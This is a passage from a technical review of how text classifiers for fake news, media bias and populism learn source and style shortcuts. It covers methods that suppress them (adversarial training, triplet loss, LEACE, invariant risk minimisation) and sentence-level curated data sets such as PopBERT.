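| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

The strongest signs of a real article were news agency conventions such as "said" and the names of weekdays, while "video", "featured image" and "Getty" indicated a fake one. Verma concludes that the classifier relied on a whole editorial style. It needed only 543 training articles to learn that style well enough to reach an F1 of 0.9334.

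### Why cleaning by hand is not enough

A simple calculation shows why a diffuse difference in style survives so much deletion. Suppose that two equally common classes differ in n independent cues. Each cue has a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and its average differs by a small amount d between the classes. Adding up the cues gives a total difference of nd and a standard deviation of √n, so the classes are √n·d standard deviations apart. If the totals are normally distributed, the best cut-off classifies correctly with probability

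accuracy = Φ(√n·d / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes start 4.2 standard deviations apart, accuracy is 98.2%. Deleting half the cues reduces the distance only by a factor of √2, which leaves accuracy at 93.1%. Even after a researcher has deleted 90% of them, it is still about 75%. Real cues are neither independent nor equally strong, but the same principle applies: many weak cues can replace the ones that have gone.

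Cleaning by hand works well for a newsletter notice or an agency's name, because someone can see it and write a rule to delete it. But house style leaves hundreds of traces, such as a preference for "said" over other verbs, and deleting enough of them would also damage the content that the classifier is supposed to judge. Chun and colleagues make the related point that some source cues may also be genuine signs of political bias.

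It is also hard to know when to stop cleaning the articles. After each round, a researcher can train a new classifier to name the outlet and check whether its accuracy has fallen to chance. Reading through the cleaned articles is no substitute, since BERT could still identify most outlets after Baly and colleagues had removed the names.

### When the topic or the collection changes

A complete source-held-out test is impossible on ISOT because all its real articles come from Reuters, so Verma split it by subject. The real articles were about US politics in the training set and world news in the test set. The fake articles in the two sets also came from different subject categories.

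The best linear classifier's average precision, which measures how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 on a random split to 0.9475 on new subjects. Fine-tuned DistilBERT did slightly better on the random split but fell further, from 1.0000 to 0.8711. Verma repeated the DistilBERT experiment with five random seeds, and it ranked the articles less well than the linear model in every run. DistilBERT's extra capacity helped it fit the training collection but made it worse at handling new subjects.

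DistilBERT's F1 on the new subjects was 0.2592, because it classified almost every article as fake. Its precision and recall imply that it classified about 77% of the Reuters world news as fake. It could not reliably recognise Reuters across subjects, so topic must have played a part alongside the source. A better cut-off would have raised F1 to 0.8023, but choosing one requires labelled articles on the new subjects. F1 on the ordinary validation data was 0.9995, so validation did not reveal the problem.

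Verma also tested the models on LIAR, a collection of 1,267 political statements that the website PolitiFact had fact-checked one by one. The area under the curve was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely above chance, and every model was less accurate than labelling every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while ISOT's articles average 415, so the change of format probably explains part of the failure.

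Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Truth over Tricks* that such failures are common but not universal. They tested detectors on 16 misinformation data sets by pairing a style, topic or sentiment with one label in training and reversing the pairing in the test. For example, when a classifier was trained on DeBERTa's frozen representations, reversing style lowered its accuracy from 97.8% to 14.1% on one data set and had no effect on five others.

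In a further experiment, a language model rewrote the texts so that formal or informal tone matched the label in the training data and contradicted it in the test data. The DeBERTa classifier's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. Mistral, a language model that was prompted without training on the labels, stayed at about 54%. It could not learn the misleading pairing without the training data, but it was also much less accurate than DeBERTa on the original texts. Wan and colleagues did not test outlet recognition. A prompted model would also not learn which outlets a collection labels "left" or "unreliable", though it may have learned some outlets' reputations in pretraining.

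## Training methods that suppress the source signal

Researchers who cannot afford new labels can keep the inherited ones and try to stop the classifier from using the source. They can change the training data or the training objective.

### Deleting cues and balancing sources

Cue deletion can remove party names and newsletter notices but, as the news collections showed, not house style. It also cannot remove a party's favourite subjects, because they appear throughout the sentences the classifier has to label.

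Source balancing limits how much text each source contributes, or gives rare sources more weight. The Left Party supplied 87% of the sentences labelled populist in the German manifestos, so equal quotas would have made left-wing economic vocabulary less useful for predicting the label. But balancing cannot separate the source from an inherited label, because a party on the populist list has no sentences labelled "non-populist" to reweight. In the clinical notes from two hospitals, both sites had notes with and without drug abuse, so a researcher could reweight them until the proportion of drug abuse notes was the same at each site.

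### Training against a source classifier

Adversarial training changes the objective instead. The encoder, the part of the network that turns a text into an internal representation, feeds two classifiers. One predicts the label and the other predicts the source. The encoder's loss is

L = L_label − λ L_source

The minus sign rewards the encoder for making the source hard to predict, and λ sets the weight of that reward. Meanwhile, the source classifier keeps learning to predict the source as well as it can. Otherwise, the encoder could make a weak classifier predict badly without removing any information about the source.

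A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the source classifier lets one training step do both jobs. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. With a step size of η, the updates are

θ_source ← θ_source − η ∂L_source/∂θ_source

θ_encoder ← θ_encoder − η (∂L_label/∂θ_encoder − λ ∂L_source/∂θ_encoder)

Ganin and colleagues developed the method in 2016 to adapt image classifiers to new kinds of pictures. Baly and colleagues applied it to news by making the second classifier predict the outlet. They tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and got the best results at 0.7.

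### Pulling articles together across outlets

Baly and colleagues also tried a triplet loss, which trains the encoder on three articles at a time. The anchor a is any article, the positive example p has the same ideology but comes from another outlet, and the negative example n has a different ideology but comes from the anchor's own outlet. The loss is

L = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

where D is the distance between two representations. The loss is zero only when the positive example is closer to the anchor than the negative one by at least the margin ε. Grouping articles by outlet would therefore raise the loss. The researchers used 35,017 triplets, each on a single topic, and then fine-tuned the encoder on the ordinary labels.

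Both methods improved accuracy on the 12 held-out outlets:

| Model | No remedy | Adversarial training | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 32.30% | 40.57% | 46.42% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 36.75% | 46.22% | 51.41% |

These gains are large, but the starting accuracy was very low. Even with the triplet loss, BERT's accuracy was only about ten points higher than that of always choosing the most common label, and still far below its accuracy on familiar outlets.

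A further experiment suggests that the triplet loss made the text more useful. Adding BERT's ordinary representation of the article to the profiles of the outlet's Twitter followers raised accuracy from 62.69% to 63.12%, but adding one trained with the triplet loss raised it to 72.00%.

In the triplet loss, the anchor and the negative example share an outlet but not a label, so at least one of them must have a label that differs from the outlet's. The whole collection has 1,080 such articles, so each appeared in the triplets more than 32 times on average. If many are opinion pieces from outlets with separate ratings for news and opinion, part of what the encoder learned may be how to distinguish news from opinion. When all labels are inherited, as in the manifestos, there are no such articles and triplets cannot be built.

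The choice of held-out outlets matters here too. In *Disentangling Structure and Style*, Hong, Cho and colleagues (2023) rebalanced the same collection, having found that its published files differed significantly from the description in the accompanying paper. Over 20 fine-tuning runs, BERT's average macro-F1 was 0.417 on one set of 12 unfamiliar outlets and 0.513 on a separate set of 12, a gap slightly larger than BERT's gain in macro-F1 from adversarial training. Their own model had no source classifier. It represented each sentence separately and learned which sentences were central to the article. It scored 0.475 and 0.525, so the change in architecture helped mainly on the harder set.

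### Why complete removal destroys the task

Suppose adversarial training succeeded completely. Let Z be the representation of a text, S its source and Y its label. With inherited labels, Y = g(S). If Z is independent of S, then for any set of representations A and any label y,

P(Z ∈ A, Y = y) = Σ P(Z ∈ A, S = s) = P(Z ∈ A) Σ P(S = s) = P(Z ∈ A) P(Y = y)

where each sum runs over the sources s with g(s) = y. So Z is also independent of Y. A classifier that uses Z can do no better than give every text the same probability, which in the two-party example would be 50%.

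Removing all information about the outlet also removes most of the information about the label, even if a few articles' labels differ from their outlet's. In the AllSides collection, predicting an article's label from its outlet's is wrong 3.11% of the time. By Fano's inequality, a standard bound in information theory, a representation independent of the outlet could then contain at most 0.23 bits of information about the label. The label's total uncertainty is 1.58 bits, so at least 85% of the information needed to determine it would be missing.

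The coherent aim is weaker, namely that Z should be independent of the source within each label class. Let I(Z;S) be the information that the representation contains about the source. Because the source determines the label, this splits into two parts:

I(Z;S) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;S|Y)

The first is information about the label. The second is whatever distinguishes sources that have the same label, such as Politico from the New York Times, and only this part should go. If both classifiers do as well as the representation allows, the adversarial loss equals a constant plus

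−(1 − λ) I(Z;Y) + λ I(Z;S|Y)

When λ is below 1, training therefore favors an encoder that keeps label information and discards the rest, but above 1 it favors discarding the label information too. The value that worked best for news, 0.7, is below this threshold.

Even the weaker aim, independence from the source within each class, needs several sources in each class. All the real articles in the ISOT fake-news collection come from Reuters, so the method would remove nothing from that class. It also leaves traits that all the sources in a class share. If every party on a populist list is in opposition, for example, the language of opposition remains.

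A classifier can also meet this condition while still using a source shortcut. For example, an encoder could identify each outlet from its punctuation and retain only the outlet's label. The representation would then be independent of the outlet within each class, but the classifier would fail on new outlets. Only a source-held-out test can reveal this, so Baly and colleagues' accuracy figures are better evidence that the shortcut has been suppressed than a failure to recover the outlet from the representation.

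Suppressing the source signal can also harm measurement. If one listed party uses populist language in 30% of its sentences and another in 15%, a perfect populism detector gives them different scores. Requiring independence within the class would penalise that difference, which is what a researcher comparing the two parties wants to measure.

### Whether the methods remove what they target

In practice, training may not achieve even this aim. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, examined the auxiliary classifier that such methods use to find the unwanted information. They assumed a favourable case where some numbers in the representation encode only the unwanted concept and identify it perfectly, while the others encode only the task. They proved that a linear classifier trained to find the concept can still use the task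 numbers if these also indicate the concept for the examples nearest its decision boundary, because using them places the boundary further from those examples.

One removal method repeatedly deletes the direction that a classifier uses to predict the unwanted concept. This also deletes some of the task information, and enough rounds can delete all of it. In experiments on four data sets, the damage grew with the correlation between concept and label. On most of the data sets, adversarial training left about as much of the concept in the representation as ordinary training did. The proofs cover only two-class problems with a frozen encoder, but they suggest that these methods would work poorly on inherited labels, where source and label are completely correlated.

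A newer technique, LEACE, calculates the smallest change to frozen representations that removes all linear traces of a concept. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) found that LEACE helps most when the source or language accounts for much of the variation between documents. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) compared it with versions that guess the sources by clustering the documents. On texts about US Supreme Court cases from three sources, a linear classifier could still identify the source with an area under the curve of 0.615 after ordinary LEACE and 0.699 after the clustering version. The scores for finding other texts about the same case were nearly equal, at 0.800 and 0.787. The paper also found that nonlinear classifiers could often recover a source or language that linear ones could not.

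Erasure suits that task because the three sources describe the same cases, so it can remove information about the source while keeping information about the subject. But an inherited label is the sum of the indicators for the sources assigned that label, so removing every linear trace of the source also removes every linear trace of the label.

### Selecting sentences before classifying them

Chun and colleagues doubted that adversarial training alone would be enough and built a model called RatAA, which chooses the sentences that the bias classifier may see. It works as follows:

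1. A sentence selector gives every sentence two scores, for how much it should help predict political bias and how much it should help predict the outlet.
2. The bias predictor receives only the 40% of sentences with the highest bias scores.
3. The source predictor receives the article without the 40% of sentences that have the highest source scores. This forces it to look for further cues instead of relying on the most obvious ones.
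4. The source predictor's gradient reaches the bias scores with its sign reversed, so the selector learns to avoid sentences that reveal the outlet.

A second version adds a regulariser that pushes the bias predictor towards equal probabilities for left, centre and right on an article if the source predictor predicts its outlet from the selected sentences with more than 80% probability. Both versions use a hierarchical attention network (HAN) without a pretrained language model.

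The researchers repeated their test of inserting one sentence typical of an outlet into articles with a different label. These are the average shares of predictions that changed, by the political label of the outlet that supplied the sentence:

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN without a remedy | 29% | 45% | 31% |
| Adversarial training | 17% | 59% | 32% |
| RatAA | 8% | 10% | 11% |
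| RatAA with regulariser | 7% | 10% | 15% |

Adversarial training reduced the effect of sentences from left-wing outlets, but the overall average stayed at about 35%. RatAA lowered the average to about 10%. Part of this drop follows from the design, since an inserted sentence that the selector leaves out cannot affect the prediction.

When Chun and colleagues repeated their outlet recovery test, the new output layer identified the outlet correctly 45% of the time for RatAA and 40% with the regulariser, compared with about 65% on average for the six earlier models. The regulariser reduced outlet recovery but did not make the predictions more stable.

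Accuracy on political bias was 62.7% with adversarial training, 67.6% with RatAA and 63% with the regulariser, against about 80% for the earlier models. This drop does not necessarily mean that the methods made classifiers worse at detecting bias, because a classifier can raise its score on this test by recognising familiar outlets, and a perfect bias detector would be marked wrong whenever an article departs from its outlet's leaning.

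As a hypothetical example, if readers agreed with the inherited label for 70% of articles, a classifier that matches 80% of the inherited labels could agree with the readers on 50% to 90% of articles, and one that matches 67.6% could agree on 37.6% to 97.6%. Either classifier might be better at measuring bias, and only content labels could show which. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that RatAA tries to remove all source cues, including any that are genuine signs of bias, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect a real loss in the ability to detect bias.

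### Filtering out the topic

Adversarial methods need to know each text's source. Chen, Walker and Saligrama (2023), in *Filtering Context Mitigates Scarcity and Selection Bias in Political Ideology Prediction*, instead tried to remove what a text is about. They represent a document as

x = c(θ) + f(θ, z) + ε

where θ describes its themes, z is the author's ideology and ε is noise. The context vector c stands for a neutral treatment of the themes, and the position vector f for how the author departs from it. To set up the context vectors, experts chose neutral words for 67 themes, such as "firearms" for guns, and left out partisan ones such as "Obamacare". A network then learned to rebuild each document from the two vectors while predicting the label from z alone.

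The main test used 220,000 speeches from the US Congress, labelled by the speaker's party. Chen and colleagues hid most of the labels, either at random or by keeping only those of the most extreme members, according to their voting records:

| Labels kept | Context filtering | Same model without context vectors | Label spreading | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, random | 92.7% | 92.9% | 90.2% | 92.8% |
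| 5%, random | 89.8% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 51.6% |
| 80%, most extreme | 81.3% | 78.3% | 84.7% | 83.6% |
| 5%, most extreme | 84.0% | 77.5% | 75.7% | 49.5% |

Label spreading gives an unlabelled speech the label of similar speeches. Context filtering gave a clear advantage when labels were scarce and came from extreme members, but none when labels were plentiful. The context vectors themselves account for 6.5 points of that advantage. The main model averages fixed GloVe word vectors instead of fine-tuning a language model, which may be why it did better than RoBERTa with so few labels.

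The method also transferred to new themes. When the labelled speeches covered only a few themes, it scored 86.1% on 60 others, compared with 81.6% without the context vectors and 58.2% for RoBERTa. Moderate authors were harder to classify. On a forum about gun control, the method correctly classified 83.1% of users who called themselves slightly liberal or slightly conservative when 80% of the labels were available, but only 56.5% when 5% were.

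Context filtering therefore addresses one part of the source signal, a party's choice of topics. Any other habit that distinguishes the parties can remain in the position vector, because training aligns that vector with the party label. Chen and colleagues report that their scores, averaged by politician, closely matched ideology scores based on votes in Congress (R² of about 0.9). But Democrats and Republicans hardly overlap on that scale, so scores from a model that only identified the party would also correlate strongly with it. The correlation within each party would be a better test.

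### Keeping only relationships that stay stable

Invariant risk minimisation uses differences between groups of training data, called environments. If a cue predicts the label well in one environment and less well in another, training should discard it, while a relationship that holds equally in both can stay. The usual version minimises

Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], summed over environments e, with the gradient taken at w = 1

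Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and Φ is the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability. The number w multiplies that output, so a larger w would make every prediction more confident. The penalty is zero when no small change in confidence would lower the loss in any environment. A classifier that relies on an unstable cue fails this condition, because its confidence is too low where the cue is reliable and too high where it is not.

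Grunenwald and colleagues tested the method in November 2026 on the three kinds of shortcut described earlier. They planted cues whose strength differed between two training environments and then reversed them in the test. They trained only a linear output layer on a frozen DistilBERT. The table gives test accuracy with ordinary training, followed by accuracy with the invariance penalty:

| Origin of the shortcut | Amazon book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
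|---|---|---|---|
| Label generates the cue | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

The penalty helped in all nine cases, but it lowered scores by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data resembling the training set, where the cue was still useful. On two of the three data sets, the gains were smallest under confounding, the usual case with inherited labels, though the environments also differed less in that condition.

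Cues with a meaning of their own were harder to suppress without lowering overall accuracy. When the researchers planted actors' names in film reviews, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 18.6 points under ordinary training and 4.9 under a strong penalty. The strong penalty also reduced overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. With a weaker penalty, overall accuracy was 74.5%, but misleading names still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points.

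Suitable environments are hard to find when labels are inherited. The method requires the cue's relation to the label to vary across environments, and in tasks where the label influences the text, it also requires label proportions to stay the same. Treating each party as an environment completely violates these requirements, since every sentence from a party has the same label. A classifier that identified the party with full confidence would have no loss and no penalty.

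Larger groupings are more promising. Two Canadian parliaments with opposite parties in power could serve as environments for separating liberals from conservatives, because the language of government switches sides between them. The penalty would then discourage the classifier from relying on that language, but not from relying on the parties' names if they predicted the label equally well in both parliaments. Using countries as environments could expose national party names and local issues as shortcuts, provided the encoder handled all the languages. The benefit is uncertain, as Grunenwald and colleagues note that earlier tests with naturally occurring groups found limited benefits or no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

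### Checking a shortcut before removing it

The methods so far suppress a source signal without first establishing which cues the classifier uses. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, starts with that question. A language model reads a sample of 5,000 training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a small program that returns true or false for any text, such as whether a negation occurs. The procedure then has four steps:

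1. It tests whether each pattern is associated with a label in one part of the data and whether the association recurs in another.
2. It examines texts where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it usually indicates. If the classifier wrongly predicts the usual label more often there than in texts without the pattern, the pattern goes forward.
3. It applies the editing test described earlier, with a second language model checking each edit, and keeps only the patterns that the classifier depends on.
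4. The confirmed patterns divide the training data into groups, by label and by whether the pattern is present. One form of retraining fits only the output layer on equal numbers from each group.

The causal check in step 3 can exclude even a very strong association. In the inference data, the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on it.

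For toxic comments, retraining the output layer raised fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy using hand-labelled groups. Including a tenth pattern, which had failed a stricter version of the causal check, lowered the worst-group result to 70.7%. Retraining the output layer did not help with natural language inference, where a method that also trains a separate model on the shortcuts alone worked better.

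Parts of this procedure would work on inherited labels. A researcher could remove a party's name from a sentence without changing the argument and see whether the populism score drops. Other parties mention the AfD, so the data contain sentences with "afd" that are labelled non-populist, as steps 2 and 4 require. But a newsletter notice that appears only in Politico never occurs with another outlet's label, so one of the groups is empty. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style, because no simple true-or-false rule captures them.

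Removing a confirmed cue leaves the inherited labels unchanged, so training still rewards the classifier for recognising the source. When Jankowski and Huber deleted party names, policy words gained importance. UNMASK could confirm those words as cues too, but the classifier would still be learning from sentences about road repair labelled "populist".

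## How sentence-level curated training data is built, and what it leaves unsolved

Labelling sentences by their content removes most of the benefit of recognising the source, because some of a populist party's sentences are then labelled populist and others are not, and a classifier cannot tell them apart by party alone.

In the invented example with two parties, populist language occurs in 15% of party A's sentences and 5% of party B's. With inherited labels, knowing the party lowers the average loss from 0.693 to zero. With content labels, a classifier that always predicts the overall rate of 10% has a loss of 0.325, and knowing the party lowers that only to 0.311. Knowing the party does not improve accuracy, because the best guess for any sentence from either party is "not populist". To reduce the loss further, the classifier has to find differences between sentences from the same party.

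The essential change is in the labels, but short units help because they let coders record variation within a source. If coders graded whole manifestos, they might give every manifesto from a populist party the same grade, and the party would again predict the label almost perfectly, even if the coders had read every page.

### The Bundestag sentences behind PopBERT

*PopBERT. Detecting populism and its host ideologies in the German Bundestag* describes such a data set, built by five researchers at the University of Stuttgart. Coders used a definition of populism much like Di Cocco and Monechi's. They marked anti-elitism and people-centrism separately, and only in sentences with moralising language. In the codebook's example, saying that the government has made a mistake does not count, but saying that "the Merkel dictatorship" has made one does. If a sentence contained either dimension,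 coders also recorded whether it expressed a left-wing or right-wing ideology.

The sentences came from 32,348 speeches given between October 2013 and October 2021. The researchers dropped the first sentence of each contribution, which is usually a greeting or a reply. Populist sentences are rare, so a simple random sample would have contained few of them. They therefore drew the first sample of 2,858 sentences equally from all parties and, within each party, equally from sentences that did and did not match an existing dictionary of populist terms.

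Seven more rounds of 500 to 1,000 sentences used active learning, in which the current classifier helps select the next sentences to code. The researchers focused on rare categories and on sentences for which the classifier's output was ambiguous. The final data set has 8,795 sentences. Five political science students coded all of them over five and a half months, with training before and during the work.

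The researchers then fine-tuned GBERT-large, a German version of BERT with 335 million weights, to give each sentence a separate probability for each of the four labels. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when coders always agree:

| Label | Sentences marked by at least one coder | Fleiss' kappa | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-elitism | 3,236 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
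| People-centrism | 1,608 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Left-wing ideology | 1,393 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Right-wing ideology | 773 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Coders disagreed most about whether language was moralising, and all of them could give reasonable grounds for their decisions. The researchers therefore gave a sentence a label if at least one coder had chosen it, rather than taking a majority vote, so that the model could learn as many forms of populism as possible. On average, fewer than two of the five coders had marked each sentence labelled people-centric.

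This rule preserves mistakes as well as unusual cases. If each of five coders independently mislabeled 5% of neutral sentences, about 23% of neutral sentences (1 − 0.95⁵) would get the label.

The F1 scores come from five-fold cross-validation, in which each of five models trained on 80% of the sentences and predicted the labels of the rest. The split was random, so the scores cannot rule out a source shortcut. They are also a poor guide to performance on ordinary speeches. The reported precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 12% of the coded sentences without anti-elitism. When the researchers ran the final model on 1.26 million Bundestag sentences, it flagged only 6.7% of them, including any it flagged correctly. The coded sentences must therefore be much harder to classify than typical ones.

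PopBERT did well on two external checks, though neither was demanding. Its averages by party correlated with the 2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey at 0.90 for anti-elitism and 0.75 for people-centrism. Its training labels did not come from expert ratings of parties, so training did not build in this agreement, as it did for the manifesto scores. But the comparison covers only a few parties, and a model that partly recognised the AfD could also rank them well. In the second check, PopBERT found at least one of the two core dimensions in 16 of 17 statements that other studies had presented as typical populism. All 17 were meant to be populist, so the check did not test whether the model wrongly flags statements that are not populist.

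### One speaker, or passages from many

*Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse* (Chalkidis, Brandl and Aslanidis, 2026) used a simpler sampling method. Four students coded all 15,025 sentences in 70 speeches that Donald Trump gave between June 2016 and January 2017. They first coded some speeches in common, reaching a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.751, and then divided up the rest. Only 5.5% of the sentences were anti-elitist and 3.4% people-centric.

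Chalkidis and colleagues say that PopBERT's labelling rule is highly permissive and led to low agreement. They are right that the rule is permissive, but it could not have caused the low agreement, because kappa compares the coders' individual decisions before the rule combines them.

Since every sentence comes from the same speaker, the source cannot help predict the label. Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.746 on the 14 latest speeches. When an expert recoded those speeches, RoBERTa's labels matched the expert's more closely than the students' labels did, with a score of 0.800 against 0.737.

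RoBERTa's score fell by about 24 points when it was tested on about 1,800 sentences from campaign speeches by five European politicians, including Marine Le Pen and Alice Weidel. Two language models that were prompted without fine-tuning scored about the same on the European speeches as on Trump's and beat RoBERTa by roughly 10 points, so the European speeches were probably not much harder in themselves. Chalkidis and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa had overfitted to Trump's style. Among the words that most influenced its anti-elitism predictions were "rigged", "Washington" and "Hillary". Using one speaker had removed the source shortcut but tied the classifier to that speaker's way of expressing populism.

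*Classifying populist language in American presidential and governor speeches* (van der Veen, Dzebo and colleagues, 2024) provides American data from more speakers. The researchers argue that clear examples of populist and non-populist sentences teach a model the features of populist ideas. To find such examples with little effort, they reused speeches that coders had already graded as a whole. The coders had justified each grade by quoting passages that were especially populist or especially pluralist (the opposite of populist). The researchers split these passages into sentences and added neutral ones, for a total of 3,530 sentences from governors and 614 from the 2016 presidential candidates.

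Giving each sentence the label of its passage avoided a second round of coding but reintroduced label inheritance on a small scale. For example, "Turning up the heat" and "There's now 400,000 dead" are both labelled "populist".

The researchers trained a separate model for each governor's term and each candidate, leaving out the passages they could match to that term or candidate. For example, the model that scored Hillary Clinton's speeches was meant to be trained without her own sentences. The matching missed about 17% of the governors' pluralist sentences and 7% of their neutral ones. On a random split of the sentences, the fine-tuned models chose the correct category out of three 66% of the time for governors and 70% for candidates.

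A curated collection may not need to be large. For governors, accuracy was 64% with 70 training sentences per category and 66% with 1,000. But it was 44% with 60 and 53% with 100, so 70 is not a reliable minimum.

### Combining sentences into a document score

Researchers usually want to compare speeches, politicians or parties, so they have to combine the sentence predictions. Like Di Cocco and Monechi, van der Veen and colleagues use the share of sentences flagged as populist, and they count a speech as populist if that share is above a single cut-off. They classified 40 of 45 presidential candidates' speeches correctly (89%), and 244 of 288 governors' speeches (85%). The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because calling every governor's speech non-populist would have been right 79% of the time.

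PopBERT's researchers hold that populism requires both dimensions, so they average the probabilities of each across a politician's sentences and multiply the averages:

populism index = (average anti-elitism) × (average people-centrism)

The index is zero if either dimension is absent, but it does not require the two to occur together. A politician who attacks the government in one speech and praises ordinary citizens in another can score as high as one who sets the people against the elite in a single sentence.

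Chalkidis and colleagues take the position of sentences into account when scoring a speech. A sentence scores 1 if it is either anti-elitist or people-centric, and 3 if it is both. If an anti-elitist sentence is next to a people-centric one, each scores 1.5, so the pair counts as much as one sentence that is both. The speech's score is based on the average of its sentence scores.

Averaging reduces random errors, but not errors that depend on the source. Let p be the true share of populist sentences, r the share of those that the classifier finds, and f the share of other sentences that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is then

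q = r·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose two parties both use populist language in 2% of their sentences, and the classifier detects 70% of those sentences. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the first party's other sentences and 3% of the second's, it would label 2.4% of the first party's sentences as populist and 4.3% of the second's. The second party would appear almost twice as populist, and adding more speeches would not correct the difference.

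The share of sentences a model flags also depends on its training data, so shares from differently trained models are not comparable. Van der Veen and colleagues trained one model on candidates and another on governors. The first flagged 21.6% of the candidates' sentences, and the second flagged 46.8% of the same sentences.

A similar problem affects comparisons over time. When Chalkidis and colleagues applied their classifier to 713 Trump speeches from 2015 to 2025, his average populism score was nearly four times as high in the 2016 general election campaign as in that year's primaries, then fell in 2020 and 2024. But the classifier's training period was mostly within that general election campaign, so it may have been best at recognising the populism of those months, and some of the peak could reflect vocabulary such as "Hillary". Coding a sample of the later speeches by hand would show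 how much populism the classifier had missed.

### What a sentence loses without its context

Chalkidis and colleagues give the example "They are acting against you!" It is populist if "they" are the political establishment, but a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone who "they" are. Their coders read the whole speech before coding its sentences, whereas the classifier received each sentence alone, so it had to reproduce some of their decisions without the context they relied on. Many of its errors involved ambiguous sentences containing words such as "American", "people" or "crooked".

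Supplying the missing context did not help. Adding up to seven preceding sentences lowered RoBERTa's macro-F1 from 0.746 to 0.733. For Qwen 3, a language model working from a prompt, adding up to five lowered it from 0.582 to 0.472. The researchers suspect that a populist sentence just before the sentence being classified biased the prediction.

Another option is to code longer passages. PopBERT's researchers think this would have reduced disagreement among their coders, but they kept to sentences because users can combine them into any larger unit. Longer passages would also give a classifier more cues to the source.

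### Correlations that survive relabelling

Content labels can still correlate strongly with the source. In PopBERT's data, the AfD's sentences received 76% of the right-wing codes (1,097 of 1,452, counting each coder's decision separately), and the Left Party's sentences received 49% of the left-wing codes. The codes may all be correct, since the AfD may well talk this way far more often than other parties. Even so, a classifier can lower its loss on the right-wing label by recognising the AfD, and may then give the party's harmless sentences too high a probability of being right-wing.

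Holding out the AfD would test for this, but it would leave only 355 right-wing codes for training. Editing party names, as suggested for inherited labels, would be an easier test. Researchers could try to weaken the correlation itself by looking for more right-wing populist sentences from other parties and more ordinary sentences from the AfD.

A classifier can also confuse combativeness with populism, because populist speeches are often combative. The largest errors that van der Veen and colleagues found were in speeches by Gavin Newsom, Mark Dayton and Hillary Clinton that attacked a political opponent. The confusion was partial, since the models correctly classified another speech in which Clinton attacked Trump. Adding combative but non-populist sentences to the training data would address the problem more directly than adding neutral ones.

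### How party names influence coders

Coders can also let the source influence their labels. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the original party names and randomly attributed each statement to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the People's Party, the radical-right Freedom Party or no party. Coders judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Because the attribution was random, any systematic differences in the labels between parties must come from the party names.

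Showing the Greens' name multiplied the odds of a more positive coding by about 2.6, and showing the Freedom Party's name roughly halved them. These figures follow from coefficients reproduced in a replication in *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025). The original study's abstract states the Freedom Party effect in the opposite direction, but the coefficients clearly indicate more negative codings. The names of the two mainstream parties had no detectable effect. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders rely on party names when a statement is ambiguous.

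The party name can help a coder work out what a vague sentence means. But when coders use it to label training data, identical sentences can get different labels depending on their source, which content labels are supposed to prevent. Researchers can hide names and speakers from coders, but coders also need context, and a coder who reads the whole speech to find out who "they" are will often learn who is speaking.

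### Language models as annotators

A language model could label all of PopBERT's sentences at a fraction of the cost and spare five students months of work. Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested whether such labels are less sensitive to party names. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each judge all five versions of the 200 Austrian statements ten times.

The models were more sensitive to the names than the human coders were. Compared with no party name, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the probability of a negative label by 17.2 points. Mainstream parties' names also had an effect, with the Social Democrats' name, for instance, making a positive label 6.7 points more likely. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the bias.

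In a second test, with 200 statements on mostly less divisive subjects, the researchers found no systematic differences between parties. The models may therefore rely on a party's name mainly when the party has a well-known position. This is worrying for research on populism, where some parties have strong reputations. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

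Language models make the problem easier to detect. A researcher can submit the same sentence under several party names and compare the answers, whereas a human coder would remember the sentence. The researcher can also easily remove the names, though other cues to the source would remain.

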